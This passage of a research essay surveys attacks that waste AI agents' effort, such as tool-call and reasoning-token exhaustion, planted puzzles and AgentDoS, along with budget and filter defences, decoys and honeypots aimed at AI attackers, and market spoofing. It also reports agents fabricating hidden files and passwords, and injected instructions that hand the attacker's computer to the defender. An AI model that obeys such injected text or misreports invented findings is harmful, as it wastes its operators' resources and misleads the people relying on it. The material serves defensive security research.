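The traps in AgentLSD were mostly meant to lead the agent away from the flag, and the extra work they caused was a side effect. Other attacks let the agent finish its task and are meant only to make the task more expensive. These attacks are harder to notice because the user still gets the right answer.

*Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack by someone who controls one of the agent's tools. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets a model call a program run by someone else. When the agent calls the attacker's tool, the tool reports progress and requests another call instead of returning the result. The model must also write a long, useless piece of text in each call. After a set number of calls, the tool returns the correct result and the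 agent answers the user's question.

The researchers tested six models on 464 questions from two standard collections. Mistral Large had the largest increase, from an average of 87 output tokens per question to 57,255, or 658-fold. The smallest increase was about 66-fold. These multiples depend heavily on how much a model normally writes. Seed-32B used the most tokens under attack, about 90,000 per question in one collection, but that was only 95 times its usual 950. The total matters more than the multiple to whoever pays the bill, and the totals were similar for all six models, at 57,000 to 90,000 tokens per question.

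The attack also slowed other users. A harmless program on the same machines produced text at about half its usual speed. The tests ran in a simulator, with one tool per question and prepared results. An agent with several tools might give up on a slow one and try another.

This attack is an unusual diversion because the agent correctly expects the extra calls to lead to the result. The calls are worthless in themselves, like a false goal, but the attacker has made the result depend on them. The agent mainly fails to allocate its effort well, because it never considers whether the answer is worth 57,000 tokens.

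In *OverThink*, by Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025), the attacker only needs to edit a page that the agent reads, adding a puzzle unrelated to the user's question and a reason to solve it first. The model works through the puzzle in its reasoning, which the user usually can't see, and then answers the question as normal. This is largely prompt injection, because the page contains an instruction to the model.

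The best puzzles for this purpose are long rather than difficult. Three reasoning models averaged about 21,000 tokens on a sudoku, but only about 9,000 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Kumar and colleagues suggest that models keep going when they can check each small step and go back to correct mistakes. If a problem is too hard for them to check their work, they have less to explore.

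The largest increase was 46-fold, for OpenAI's o1 on questions about short passages. Here too, the multiple reflects the easy questions as much as the attack. Across five kinds of task, o1 used between 7,150 and 7,710 reasoning tokens under attack, compared with 160 to 1,300 normally. The planted puzzle took a roughly fixed number of tokens, so the multiple was largest where the real question needed the least thought. Accuracy mostly changed by only a few points, with exceptions such as Claude 3.7's fall from 80% to 66% on murder mysteries.

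Kumar and colleagues also hid puzzles in files that coding agents read. The finished programs passed every test, but in the worst cases Claude Code used 2.8 times as many reasoning tokens, Codex 4.3 times and OpenCode 12.7 times. The three agents ran on different models, so the difference could come from the models or the surrounding software.

Newer models used more reasoning tokens under attack. GPT-5 used about 3,600 and the older o3-mini used 2,200, although both used about 560 on the same kind of question without the attack. Claude Fable 5 used about 3,900, compared with 1,700 for Claude 3.7. A model trained to work persistently through hard problems may be easier to occupy with a pointless one. *OTora* extends this type of attack to agents, making them either reason more or use tools more while still completing the task correctly.

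### Flaws in the software around the model

An agent can also run out of disk space or memory. In *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, Luo, Dai and colleagues checked 20 popular open-source agents for flaws that could cause this. Their program, AgentDoS, searches an agent's code for places where the agent stores data. It then writes ordinary-looking requests that reach those places and keeps refining the ones that use the most resources. It found 36 previously unknown flaws in 16 of the 20 agents.

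One agent, for example, could download files for its users. It allowed only about ten exchanges per session and stopped each download after 30 seconds, which limited a file to roughly 300 MB. But it didn't delete the files when a session ended, so an attacker could accumulate them by opening new sessions. A thousand downloads of that size would take up 300 GB.

These attacks make the agent stop working, whereas those of Zhou and colleagues and Kumar and colleagues leave it with a correct but expensive answer. Because the agent is doing what a user asked, with no false signal, these attacks are not diversion in the strict sense. They do show why a limit on each step can fail, since an attacker who can restart as often as he likes will get past any limit that resets each time.

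### Limiting what a false lead can cost

The simplest remedy is to cap usage, and Zhou and colleagues tested limits on tokens and tool calls. The limits reduced use per question, but the attack still succeeded against most models by using up whatever the limit allowed. A cap of 10,000 tokens would have cut Mistral Large's highest average use by more than 80%, but would still have allowed 115 times its normal use.

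Caps work better against storage attacks, where the agent seldom needs more than a known amount of storage. After Luo and colleagues reported a flaw in AutoGPT, its developers limited each download to 100 MB and each working folder to 1 GB, and made the software delete the folder when the task ends. Luo and colleagues consider such measures effective, but warn that a strict limit can block legitimate work, such as reviewing scientific papers, which may require many large files.

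A low cap would have the same drawback in AgentLSD's puzzles. A limit of 40 turns would have saved effort on many hopeless runs, but Gemma-4 needed about 49 turns to solve the database puzzle with the fake error page. The cap would have stopped it before it succeeded, which would help a rival who wanted the agent to miss the flaw.

Golinelli and colleagues therefore suggest limiting how long an agent pursues a lead that keeps producing no evidence, and saving the original objective so that the agent can return to it after a dead end. If GPT-OSS had left each decoy after four steps, it would have used about ten fewer steps in a typical run. Nobody has tested these suggestions in AgentLSD, and they could also hurt performance. In the puzzle that no model solved, the site hides the output of the attacker's commands, so the right approach looks unproductive until the end, and an agent that quickly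 drops leads that produce no evidence would abandon it.

### Checking where information comes from

Golinelli and colleagues also suggest labeling each piece of information with its source, but this is untested too. Such labels would help an agent that compares its own system's logs with text typed in by a visitor. They would help less in these puzzles, because the real and false clues come from the same website, and an agent that distrusted the whole site would have no clues to use.

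Independent confirmation is more promising here. The checking service gave agents a reliable way to test a flag and kept fake flags from counting as successes, but agents still wasted effort before they submitted anything. Every run had the service, so the tests don't show how much it helped. A fake administrators' area has no such service, so the agent must investigate it to learn that it is useless, and that investigation also wastes effort.

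Several researchers have tested filters, with mostly poor results. Zhou and colleagues tried one that flags text to which a language model assigns a low probability, but the text in their attack was more probable than the text in many legitimate tools. They also asked models to monitor their own behaviour, and had two safety models judge the whole record of a run. These monitors caught fewer than 3% of the attacks. The safety models check for harmful content, which a long series of pointless tool calls doesn't contain.

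Kumar and colleagues found that three commercial or open-source guards against prompt injection flagged none of the planted puzzles. Having another model rewrite each page before the agent read it worked better. The amount of reasoning the agent did fell to half its normal level under one version of the attack and rose by only 50% under another. Kumar and colleagues call existing defences largely ineffective, which seems too harsh on rewriting as a way to control costs. But accuracy fell from 60% to 40% or 50%, perhaps because the rewriting removed details the agent needed. All the accuracy figures in this test are multiples of ten, which suggests the sample was very small.

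Rewriting every page also uses tokens. In *A Survey on Agentic Security*, Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025) reviewed 274 papers and found that stronger protection consistently takes more time and tokens. As with checking alarms, a defence against wasted effort has to use less effort than it saves. Most of the defences they reviewed target injected instructions, so false evidence gets less attention.

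### A budget that the agent cannot renew

In *Bounded Autonomy*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested a system that combines budgets, progress checks and a limited chance to recover. A program outside the agent divides a task into steps and gives each step a token budget based on what similar tasks used without an attack. Before each call to the model, the program reserves the maximum number of tokens the call could use, and it blocks the call if too few remain. It also interrupts an agent that repeats the same call or makes no progress.

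To decide whether a step is finished, the program looks at the records of the business involved, such as its list of orders. It doesn't rely on what the agent or a tool reports. If an attack interrupts a step, the agent can try again using a separate recovery budget, which all the steps share and which never refills:

total cap = budget for ordinary work + recovery budget

Suppose the cap is 300,000 tokens and the operator reserves a fifth for recovery. Ordinary work can then use 240,000 tokens, and recovery can use 60,000 in total, however many failures an attacker causes. Within a single task, this closes the gap that Luo and colleagues found in the file-downloading agent. If an attacker can start new tasks, the operator would also need a limit across tasks.

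Chen and colleagues tested the system on simulated customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight. They compared it with an agent that had the same list of steps but none of the controls. Both ran on Qwen3.8-Flash in the following tests, which show the strongest version of each attack:

| Attack | Tokens per task without the controls | Tokens per task with the controls | Change in success rate |
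|---|---|---|---|
| None | 179,400 | 179,800 | None |
| Planted text that stays in the agent's context | 274,700 | 212,800 | 14 points lower |
| Oversized tool results | 912,800 | About 211,000 | 3 points lower |
| Repeated false error messages | 218,300 | 207,200 | 5 points higher |

The controls used almost no extra tokens when there was no attack. They removed about 96% of the extra tokens caused by oversized results, but only about 30% of those caused by false errors. False errors are the closest to a false lead, since they encourage the agent to keep trying something that will not work. They also added the fewest tokens, so there were fewer to remove.

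Counting tokens per task can make the controls look better than they are, because an agent that gives up early uses fewer tokens. With planted text, the success rate fell from 57% to 43%. Dividing tokens per task by the success rate gives about 482,000 tokens per completed task without the controls and 495,000 with them, so the controls saved no tokens by this measure. With false errors, tokens per completed task fell from about 508,000 to 432,000, a larger saving than the table shows.

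The design suits routine work, where an operator knows the steps in advance and can look up whether each one is complete. A search for an unknown security flaw has no steps known in advance. The checking service in AgentLSD can confirm the final flag, but no record shows whether an agent on its fifteenth turn is getting closer to it, so the program would have to guess when to interrupt the agent.

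## Decoys used against AI attackers

When an AI agent attacks a computer system, the attacker is the target of the diversion and the defender is the rival. The attacker cannot know in advance which leads into the system are worth following, and the defender can plant as many false ones as it likes.

Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, trace honeypots back to at least the 1980s and describe two main purposes, occupying attackers and learning about them. A decoy can also serve as an alarm, often called a canary, because honest users should have no reason to touch it. Skilled humans tend to see through simple decoys, and elaborate ones aren't worth building for basic attack scripts. Bridges and colleagues therefore argue that language-model agents are the most suitable attackers to design honeypots for.

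### How a decoy draws an agent in

*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) tests Mantis, one of the first systems built to trap AI attackers, against simulated attacks. The attacking agent starts with only a machine's address, scans the machine to see what services are running, and then concentrates on the one that looks easiest to break into. Mantis adds a fake service that looks easier than the real ones, such as a file server that lets anybody log in.

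The decoy waits until the agent has logged in and appears to have made progress, then sends it instructions that a human visitor would not see on the screen. Waiting helps the defender because a visitor who exploits the decoy's flaw is probably hostile. Pasquini and colleagues also found that agents were easier to steer once they had committed to an attack and it seemed to be working.

In one version of Mantis, the instructions send the agent into a fake file system to look for data it supposedly needs. Every folder contains more folders with tempting names, without end, so the agent uses up its budget searching for a file that does not exist. The defender can increase the attacker's costs by listing thousands of folders at each level, because the model has to read them all. In the other version, the instructions trick the agent into giving the defender control of the attacker's own computer.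 This is a counterattack rather than a diversion, and Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge that it raises legal and ethical problems.

The researchers tested the Mantis defence against three agents, running on GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that attacked three easy practice machines. Each attack could last up to 30 rounds. Without Mantis, the agents captured the flag in 134 of 150 runs. With it, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, and the defender achieved its own aim in about 95% of runs. The researchers chose easy machines because agents that fail at hard ones anyway would make any defence look effective.

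A decoy has to be easy to exploit as well as attractive. Some agents made mistakes when attacking a fake login page, gave up on it and broke into the real service instead. The agents that entered the endless file system never tried to turn back, and Pasquini and colleagues conclude that they would continue indefinitely. But no attack could last more than 30 rounds, and the decoy repeated its instructions with every list of folders. The test therefore shows only that the agents stayed until their budget ran out while being repeatedly instructed to continue.

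### Hidden instructions and false evidence

Mantis works mainly by prompt injection. A year later, *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) presented CHeaT, a tool that plants misleading text in a network's files, logs and web pages. Most of its 15 techniques need no injected instructions, and 11 rely on misinformation, such as a false version number that makes a program appear to have a well-known flaw.

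In one experiment, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues gave an agent access to a file server with many ordinary folders and one called "private_docs", which contained 250 more folders nested inside each other. In 20 trials, the agent consistently went to the bottom. In another experiment, each of three files listed the next as the location of a password, and the last pointed back to the first. GPT-4o recognised the loop but kept rereading the files in case it had missed something. After three cycles it began to invent hidden files, and after eight it invented hidden passwords.

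An agent that keeps following the loop may still falsely believe it is a trail, or it may recognise the loop and be using its effort badly, unless it has good reason to think it misread something the first time. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues think agents tend to exhaust one lead before trying another because language models produce text one token at a time, and they expect this habit to persist in future models. That prediction already looks too strong, since two of the models tested in AgentLSD typically left a decoy after about four steps.

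CHeaT protected all 11 practice machines in the study. The attackers were older models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the researchers assumed that no human would help an agent that got stuck. They counted a planted falsehood as successful once it entered the agent's summary of what it knew, so those success rates measure how often agents accepted false statements rather than how often their attacks failed.

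How long a decoy keeps working depends partly on whether it uses instructions or false evidence. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers increasingly train models to resist injected instructions, so decoys that rely on them are more likely to fail. A decoy that presents false evidence, such as a fake version number, gives the model no instruction to resist.

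Some decoys trigger a model's own safety rules instead of giving it a command or a false lead. In July 2026, Tracebit's *Context bombs* described short strings, hidden in fake passwords, that do this and make the model refuse to continue. Across five models and 152 runs, the strings reduced complete takeovers of a cloud account from 36% of runs to 1%. The agent stops instead of wasting its effort, so this is not a diversion. In *Hiding Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, Schneier points out that the method works only on models with such rules, and he expects more attackers to use models without them.

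### Nine traps in a cloud account

Tracebit later used the name Context Bombs for a wider family of traps, most of which affect the agent through what it finds. Tracebit has a commercial interest in its results. Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026) describes it as a supplier of decoy resources and credentials, and the company admits to being "naturally biased".

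Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) reports 773 simulated attacks by seven models on an Amazon Web Services cloud environment. Each agent started with a low-privilege account and had two hours to reach any of nine objectives, such as reading protected data or gaining more privileges. Tracebit tried nine traps, first one at a time and then together, with about ten runs per model for each arrangement. One trap drew agents into cracking encrypted material, another offered a slow recovery service that kept them waiting and retrying, and a third encouraged them to disclose their access and intentions.

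The baseline already included ordinary canaries, so the comparison measures what the new traps added to standard decoys, rather than the effect of having decoys at all.

| Measure | Ordinary canaries only | With all nine traps added |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached at least one objective | 70 of 71 | 13 of 70 |
| Runs that reached one within five minutes | 41 of 71 | 0 of 70 |
| Average objectives per run | 2.48 | 0.23 |
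| Model cost per objective, six models | $1.33 | $31.10 |

*'Context Bombs' Cut AI Attack Success by Misleading Agents With Fake Targets* (Townsend, 2026), a SecurityWeek report, summarised the results as a fall in attack success of "up to 91%" and a 23-fold rise in the cost of a successful attack. Both numbers come from Tracebit, but the summary doesn't describe either quite accurately.

The 91% is the fall in the average number of objectives reached per run, from 2.48 to 0.23, across all seven models, so "up to" is wrong. If an attack counts as successful when it reaches at least one objective, the success rate fell from 99% to 19%, a relative drop of 81%. For four of the models (GPT-5.6 Cyber, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek), successes fell from 39 in 40 runs to none. With all the traps in place, GPT-6 Astra still succeeded in eight of its ten runs, Opus in three and GLM in two.

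The 23-fold figure is the increase in model cost per objective reached, including money spent on runs that reached none. It excludes GPT-5.6 Cyber because some of its cost records were incomplete. Spending per run rose by a factor of 1.6 to 3.9, depending on the model, so most of the 23-fold increase comes from agents reaching fewer objectives. Astra's average cost per run rose from $5.55 to $21.77, while the number of objectives it reached per run fell from 2.4 to 1.1. Its cost per objective therefore rose about ninefold, from $2.30 to about $20.

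Even $31 would not deter many criminals. Tracebit considers wasting attackers' money less important than keeping them from their objectives, since some attackers have plenty of money and can run many attempts at once. GLM succeeded in two of ten runs. If an attacker started ten independent runs with the same chance of success, at least one would succeed 89% of the time. More runs would also be more likely to trigger a canary, so the defence depends on somebody responding to the alerts.

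Delay helps for the same reason. In Tracebit's July tests, agents took a critical action after 14 minutes on average, leaving defenders about eight minutes to respond to the first alert. With all nine traps in place, Astra worked for an average of 81 minutes instead of nine. Some of that time came after it had reached an objective, so the defender may not have gained the full 72 minutes.

One agent's comments suggest that false beliefs were not the only cause of the waste. Tracebit's fuller account, *Making attacking agents pay with Context Bombs*, describes a run with 825 pages that contained the same six fragments. GLM recognised that the fake service behind them was effectively endless. Against another trap, it wrote, "The treadmill MUST end somewhere." It kept going anyway, which suggests a poor rule for when to stop, although such comments may not match what drives an agent's actions.

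Another reason for caution is that Tracebit designed both the environment and the traps, and left out runs that ended in refusals, blocks by the model's provider or technical failures. With only about ten runs per arrangement, small differences between models could also be due to chance. The fall from 70 successes to 13 is far too large to be due to chance, but another researcher would have to repeat the test in a different environment to show how widely the result applies.

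### Averages that leave out failed attacks

Tracebit also reports the average time agents took to reach their first objective. This average excludes runs that never reached one, so it can make a trap look useless or even helpful to the attacker.

Suppose that ten attacks all succeed without decoys, five of them in 5 minutes and five in 45, for an average of 25 minutes. The defender then adds a decoy that stops the five slow attacks and delays the fast ones to 10 minutes. The decoy has delayed or stopped every attack, but attackers appear more than twice as fast because the average covers only successful attacks and falls to 10 minutes.

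A similar problem affects the results for GPT-5.6 Cyber. Six of its ten runs against one of the traps never reached an objective, so Tracebit warns that the average time covers only the other four. GLM's result with the encryption trap is easier to interpret because all ten of its runs succeeded both with and without the trap, so both averages include every run. With the trap, its average time to the first objective rose from 4.0 to 31.2 minutes.

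A simple solution is to count how many of all runs succeeded by a fixed time, as the five-minute row in the table does. Tracebit calls that row exploratory, so it may have chosen the five-minute mark after seeing the results. Another solution is to count each failed run as lasting the full two hours. In the invented example, this would raise the average from 25 minutes to 65, which reflects the decoy's effect much more accurately.

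### A report that called real targets fake

Tracebit's most effective single trap, at least against four of the models, was a fake penetration-test report. The report, like those security testers write after looking for weaknesses in a client's systems, labelled real targets as canaries. Cyber, Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek reached an objective in 39 of 40 baseline runs, but in only two of 40 when the report was the only trap. Some agents accepted the warning and stopped early, although they could have broken into the targets.

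An ordinary honeypot makes something worthless look valuable, while the report made valuable things look dangerous. The fabricated threat was detection, since touching a canary would give the intruder away. The agents held back in response, so the report worked more by keeping them from the real targets than by wasting their effort.

A wary intruder can reason correctly and still be fooled if he believes a document that the defender had every reason to write. Suppose he gains 100 if a stolen password works and loses 150 if it is a canary. He should try it if he thinks the chance of a canary is below 40%. If all he knows is that one password in five is fake, he should try it. If a report then convinces him that this one is almost certainly fake, he should leave it alone.

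The same weakness can affect an agent doing honest work. A guard who has learned that thieves throw gravel to distract him may ignore a noise at the front door and check the back. A thief who knows this can phone him and say that the noise at the back door is only gravel. The guard's wariness protects him from the first trick but lets the thief mislead him with a false warning. An agent therefore needs evidence before it dismisses something as a trap, as well as before it accepts something as genuine.

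GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, reached objectives sooner with the fake report than without it, according to Tracebit. Tracebit does not say why, but a report that names real targets can help an agent find them if the agent doubts or tests the labels. If this explanation is right, the same document protected the defender against four models and helped a stronger one. A defender who does not know which model is attacking can't be sure what effect the report will have.

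Uncertainty can slow an attacker even without a false report. At the Black Hat security conference, OpenAI recommended planting fake credentials partly for this reason. In remarks Tracebit quotes, the company argued that an agent unsure whether a credential will work or set off an alarm has to spend time working it out. This benefit depends on the attacker knowing that decoys exist, whereas a honeypot meant to lure an agent works best when the agent suspects nothing. Pasquini and colleagues note in *Say Shibboleth* that attacking agents recognise decoys far more often when their operators have briefed them about decoys.

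### Decoys compared with fixing the flaw

A defender could also repair the weakness that the attacker is using. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, November 2026) compared this with adding decoys. The target was a small web service holding invented records, and one of its pages leaked the key to those records. An agent running on a small model (4 billion parameters) attacked the service 20 times under each of three conditions.

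| Condition | Attacks that obtained the records | Attacks in which the defence cut the agent off |
|---|---|---|
| The page leaks the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| The leak is closed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| The leak is closed and the page gives out a fake key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Closing the leak stopped every attack, so the fake key added only detection. When the agent tried to use the key, the system identified the agent as an intruder and blocked its requests for 15 minutes. Ghifiardi concludes that repairs prevent attacks and that decoys mainly provide a fast and specific alarm.

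That conclusion fits this test, but the design could not have shown any preventive benefit from the fake key, because the agent could no longer exploit the service's one known weakness. A real network probably has flaws that its owner doesn't know about, and an alarm could stop an attacker before it reaches one of them. To test this, researchers would need to leave a second, hidden flaw in both repaired versions and see whether the fake key led to the agent's removal in time.

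The position of a decoy also mattered, because an agent is more likely to take one placed where it would look anyway. In an earlier trial, Ghifiardi placed decoys beside the leaking page instead of replacing the leak. An agent on a slightly larger model ignored them all and took the records in six requests. It had already found what it needed, so it had no reason to explore. The trial had only one run with each of two sets of decoys, but the result agrees with the failures of Mantis, where agents went to the real service once the decoy proved difficult.

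Ghifiardi also found a problem for canaries in general. They rely on honest users leaving them alone, which AI agents may not do. In one trial with several agents, a legitimate agent that already had the correct key in its instructions still visited the page, used the fake key it found there instead and lost its access.

Even if honest agents rarely take the bait, most alarms can be false. Suppose one visiting agent in a thousand is hostile. If 95% of hostile agents and 1% of honest ones take the bait, only about 9% of the agents that set off the alarm are hostile. A defender who permanently banned all of them would mostly ban customers. Ghifiardi recommends limited, easily reversed responses, such as the 15-minute block.

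### Moving an intruder to a copy

Blocking an attacker reveals that it has been detected. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) tested a defence that instead lets the attacker continue among decoys. Before any attack, two agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read a web application's source code, predict where an attacker will probe, and plan decoy pages and fake passwords. The agents are not told the application's actual flaw. Planning took roughly 7 to 16 minutes and cost just over $2 for a typical application.

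During an attack, ordinary software monitors each visitor. It marks a visitor as a suspect after a suspicious request, and as a confirmed attacker if the visitor touches a decoy, uses a fake password or attacks one of the predicted weak points. It then sends all the attacker's new requests to an isolated copy of the application, which contains a fake secret. The attacker can keep working, but can only break into the copy.

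Roh and colleagues ran each task once without the defence and once with it. The attackers were Claude Opus 4.8 and ARTEX, an attack program that ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash in these tests. Criminals and spies had used ARTEX in real intrusions.

| Attacker and tasks | Real target compromised without the defence | Real target compromised with it |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, 40 tasks used in designing the defence | 26 | 5 |
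| ARTEX, the same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 |
| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 |

Nine of ARTEX's 40 runs with the defence were invalid, for reasons such as a failed setup or the use of a forbidden web tool. None of the recorded runs, valid or invalid, compromised the real target. The third row matters most because the designers could have unintentionally fitted the defence to the first 40 tasks.

ARTEX could still break in almost as well as before. With the defence in place, its attacks worked on the copy in 14 of the 40 original tasks and 12 of the 20 new ones. The software usually identified ARTEX after five or six requests, in less than half a minute, and the copy then handled more than 90% of its requests. ARTEX was therefore pursuing a false goal for most of the attack, because the copy had no value.

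Both attackers had instructions to be sceptical of convenient shortcuts, but more caution would not have helped after the switch because there was no valuable target left to find. An agent that recognised a decoy could stop wasting effort on it, but could not get back to the real application just by choosing another lead. In other recent systems, attackers can still reach the real flaw. Roh and colleagues cite one of these, AgentTrap, which reduced attack success only from 95.8% to 79.2%, although it was tested with different tasks and attackers.

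The defence works only if it identifies the attacker in time. In two of ARTEX's valid runs on the original tasks, several harmful requests reached the real application before the defence identified the attacker, but none succeeded. Opus 4.8 got past the defence on five tasks, including one where it obtained the real secret before the software had confirmed it as an attacker. The software also has to keep recognising the same visitor, which was easy in the test because each attacker had its own connection.

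Roh and colleagues did not compare moving the attacker to a fake copy of the application with simply blocking it once detected. Blocking might have protected the real application just as well, since both methods rely on the same alarm. The results therefore support early detection more firmly than the deception that follows it. Moving the attacker also has a drawback, because an honest user mistaken for an attacker would stay on the fake application indefinitely. A harmless program that followed links never triggered the switch in 117 recorded runs, but it did not log in, search or upload files as real users do.

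Unlike a block, the copy can give the attacker false information. ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of its 110 valid runs with deception, including runs with a more elaborate version of the defence. In 20 of those 30, it had not broken into anything, so the lure alone had produced the false finding. A criminal who receives such a report may waste more time trying to use or sell the secret. Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs, but the two attackers had different instructions and the researchers recorded their findings differently.

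Suspecting one decoy did not reliably make ARTEX suspect others. In five reports, it called one item a decoy or trap but presented another planted value as genuine. In one of these, both items came from the same file. *Hacking the Hackers* (Prinos, Brush and Denton, 2026), a paper from the security company Horizon3.ai, compared 10,962 decisions by 21 models with those of 47 human security testers. It concluded that deception still works on AI attackers, but for different reasons than on people. Roh and colleagues cite the same research for the finding that models keep acting on traps they say they have recognised. A defender's decoy can therefore keep an agent busy even after the agent has correctly described it as fake.

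## False signals in markets, war and live agent systems

Financial markets have the longest record of false signals aimed at other people's programs. In one American case, a court heard how a trader designed the signals, what they earned him and what three rival firms lost. The evidence from war, the web and working language-model agents is newer and less complete.

### Orders that nobody means to fill

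An exchange keeps an order book, which lists all current offers to buy and sell at each price. Trading programs use it to predict where the price is heading. If people want to buy far more shares than others are offering, the price will probably rise. Spoofing means placing orders that the trader intends to cancel before anyone trades against them, to make supply or demand look larger than it is.

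Suppose a program values a share by averaging the best price on each side, and gives more weight to the selling price when more people want to buy:

estimate = (buying price × shares offered + selling price × shares wanted) ÷ (shares offered + shares wanted)

Buyers want 500 shares at $10.00 and a trader is offering 500 at $10.02, so the program's estimate is $10.01. The program buys only when its estimate comes within a fifth of a cent of the selling price, so it waits. The trader adds false orders to buy 4,500 shares at $10.00. The estimate rises to about $10.018, the program buys his 500 shares at $10.02, and he cancels the false orders. If he then uses false sell orders to buy the shares back from the program at $10.00, he makes $10 at its expense.

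Momentum ignition has the same purpose but uses real trades. Suppose a trader quickly buys 900 shares at an average of $10.04, which pushes the price up. If other programs treat the rise as the start of a trend and buy too, he may be able to sell them his shares at $10.08 and make $36. If nobody follows and he has to sell at $10.00, he loses $36. At these prices, the trick is profitable only if it works more than half the time. Spoofing carries less risk, because the trader loses only if somebody trades against a false order before he cancels it.

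The 900 shares really did change hands, and a program that checked would confirm this. The program goes wrong when it treats the purchases as evidence of what other people believe about the share. Manheim therefore classes momentum ignition as adversarial optimisation and spoofing as false evidence.

### A program built to provoke other programs

Michael Coscia traded futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. In August 2011 he began using two programs that he had commissioned for the purpose. Their designer, Jeremiah Park, testified that Coscia wanted them to act like a decoy, and that he took this to mean getting a reaction from other algorithms. The appeal judge, Ripple (2017), in *USA v. Michael Coscia*, describes one round of trading in copper:

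| Coscia's aim | Small order | Large orders on the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Sell at a high price | Sell 5 contracts at 32755 | Buy orders at 32740, then 32745, then 32750 |
| Buy back at a lower price | Buy 5 contracts at 32750 | Sell orders for 184 contracts at 32770, then 32765 |

Both small orders went through, and the programs cancelled the large ones. The round took about two-thirds of a second and gained Coscia five units per contract, the smallest amount the price of copper could move. He repeated this tens of thousands of times in about ten weeks and made $1.4 million. He placed more than 450,000 large orders, so each earned him about $3 on average.

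That was a good return only because the large orders, which at times put up to $50 million at risk, rarely led to a trade. The programs cancelled a large order after a set number of milliseconds, as soon as somebody started to fill it, or once the small order had gone through. On the Intercontinental Exchange, Coscia placed 24,814 large orders and traded on 0.5% of them, or about 124. Other traders filled about 52% of his 6,782 small orders. *Spoofing Conviction Upheld* (2017), by the law firm Willkie, gives his fill rates on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange as 0.08% for large orders and 35.61% for small ones.

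Coscia testified that he had watched his screen for "weeks or years" and noticed that people traded more when one side of the market was larger than the other. He offered this as an innocent explanation, and his lawyer argued that the orders were real because anyone could have traded against them. The jury convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to three years in prison. His account still shows how a rival can learn how a target responds without seeing its code.

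Three trading firms described their losses at the trial. Citadel lost $480 in 400 milliseconds, Teza Technologies lost $10,000 in an hour, and XTX Markets "probably" lost low hundreds of thousands of dollars. A person can't read an order book and decide to trade several times in 400 milliseconds, so a program presumably made Citadel's trades. Its goal of making money was sound, but its estimate of demand was wrong. Teza's loss is harder to excuse because an hour allows thousands of rounds of trading, and a program that gave large orders less weight each time they vanished should have stopped losing sooner. But the testimony does not explain how Teza's program worked, and it may have had no way to detect that the orders came from one trader.

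These losses don't show what share of the traders Coscia misled were programs. Nobody has to prove this in a spoofing case, because American law defines the offence by the intent of the person who places the order. Court records are therefore good evidence of what the deceiver planned, but they contain much less about why the deception worked.

### Spoofing cases since 2025

In August 2025, the court that had upheld Coscia's conviction heard an appeal by three former JPMorgan traders in another spoofing case. They argued that their false orders were not fraud because the orders did not misrepresent an essential part of the bargain. The court rejected this argument, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *Seventh Circuit Holds Spoofing Is Fraud*.

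A month later, the US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), settled charges against the trader Brett Falloon and the firm Flatiron Futures Traders. They had to pay $200,000 for spoofing in stock-index futures between May and December 2022, and Falloon was banned from trading for 12 months, according to Mondo Visione's *CFTC Sanctions Colorado Trader And Illinois Company To Pay $200,000 For Spoofing* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *CFTC Sanctions Colorado Trader for Futures Spoofing on CME* adds that his false orders allegedly contained five times as many contracts as his real ones. In the second half of Coscia's copper round, the ratio of false to real contracts was 184 to 5, or about 37 to one.

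In May 2026 the CFTC found that Sidney Lebental had spoofed on about 50 occasions, mainly in futures on long-term US government bonds. Bloomberg Law's *New York Trader to Pay CFTC $200,000 Over Alleged Spoofing* (2026) reports that he agreed to pay $200,000 and stop trading commodity interests for a month, without admitting or denying the allegations. A settlement on those terms is weaker evidence than a jury's verdict after a seven-day trial. The number of cases also doesn't show how common spoofing is, because it depends partly on how many cases regulators choose to pursue.

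### A false report of explosions

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press, a news agency, and posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. MPR News' *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013) reports that the hackers had first sent deceptive emails to the agency's staff network. The Dow Jones index of American shares fell about 1%, from 14,697 to 14,554. According to the Press Herald, the fall lasted two minutes. The agency then announced that the report was false, and prices recovered.

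This was a fabricated threat, but it is unclear how much of the fall programs caused. Press Herald reported that algorithms did more than half of daily stock trading, but that does not show who sold during those two minutes. Joe Saluzzi, a critic of high-speed trading, thought programs may have read the tweet and sold. Irene Aldridge, a consultant on trading algorithms, said most news-reading programs simply counted positive and negative words. Other experts thought people stopped buying while they read the tweet, and programs treated the pause as a sign that the price would drop. The Conversation's *Why the AP hack is likely to happen again* also found the role of automated trading unclear, and put part of the blame on human traders.

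If the second explanation is right, the programs responded to a real change in the order book, which people had caused by reacting to the lie. The programs never processed the lie itself, so a filter for false news would not have helped them.

The sellers were not necessarily gullible either. If a real attack that injured the president would have cut share prices by 10%, a 1% fall would be consistent with traders giving the report a one in ten chance of being true. That would be quite sceptical of a message from a major news agency's own account. Some programs may still have sold without making any such estimate, but the price alone doesn't show whether they did.

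The record also doesn't show that a rival gained. A group called the Syrian Electronic Army claimed responsibility, but nobody had corroborated this when Press Herald published its article, which names no one who profited from the fall. Someone who bet on lower prices just before the tweet could have made money. The case shows that a false threat can move a market, but not that anyone used one to beat a competitor.

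### Drones sent to draw fire

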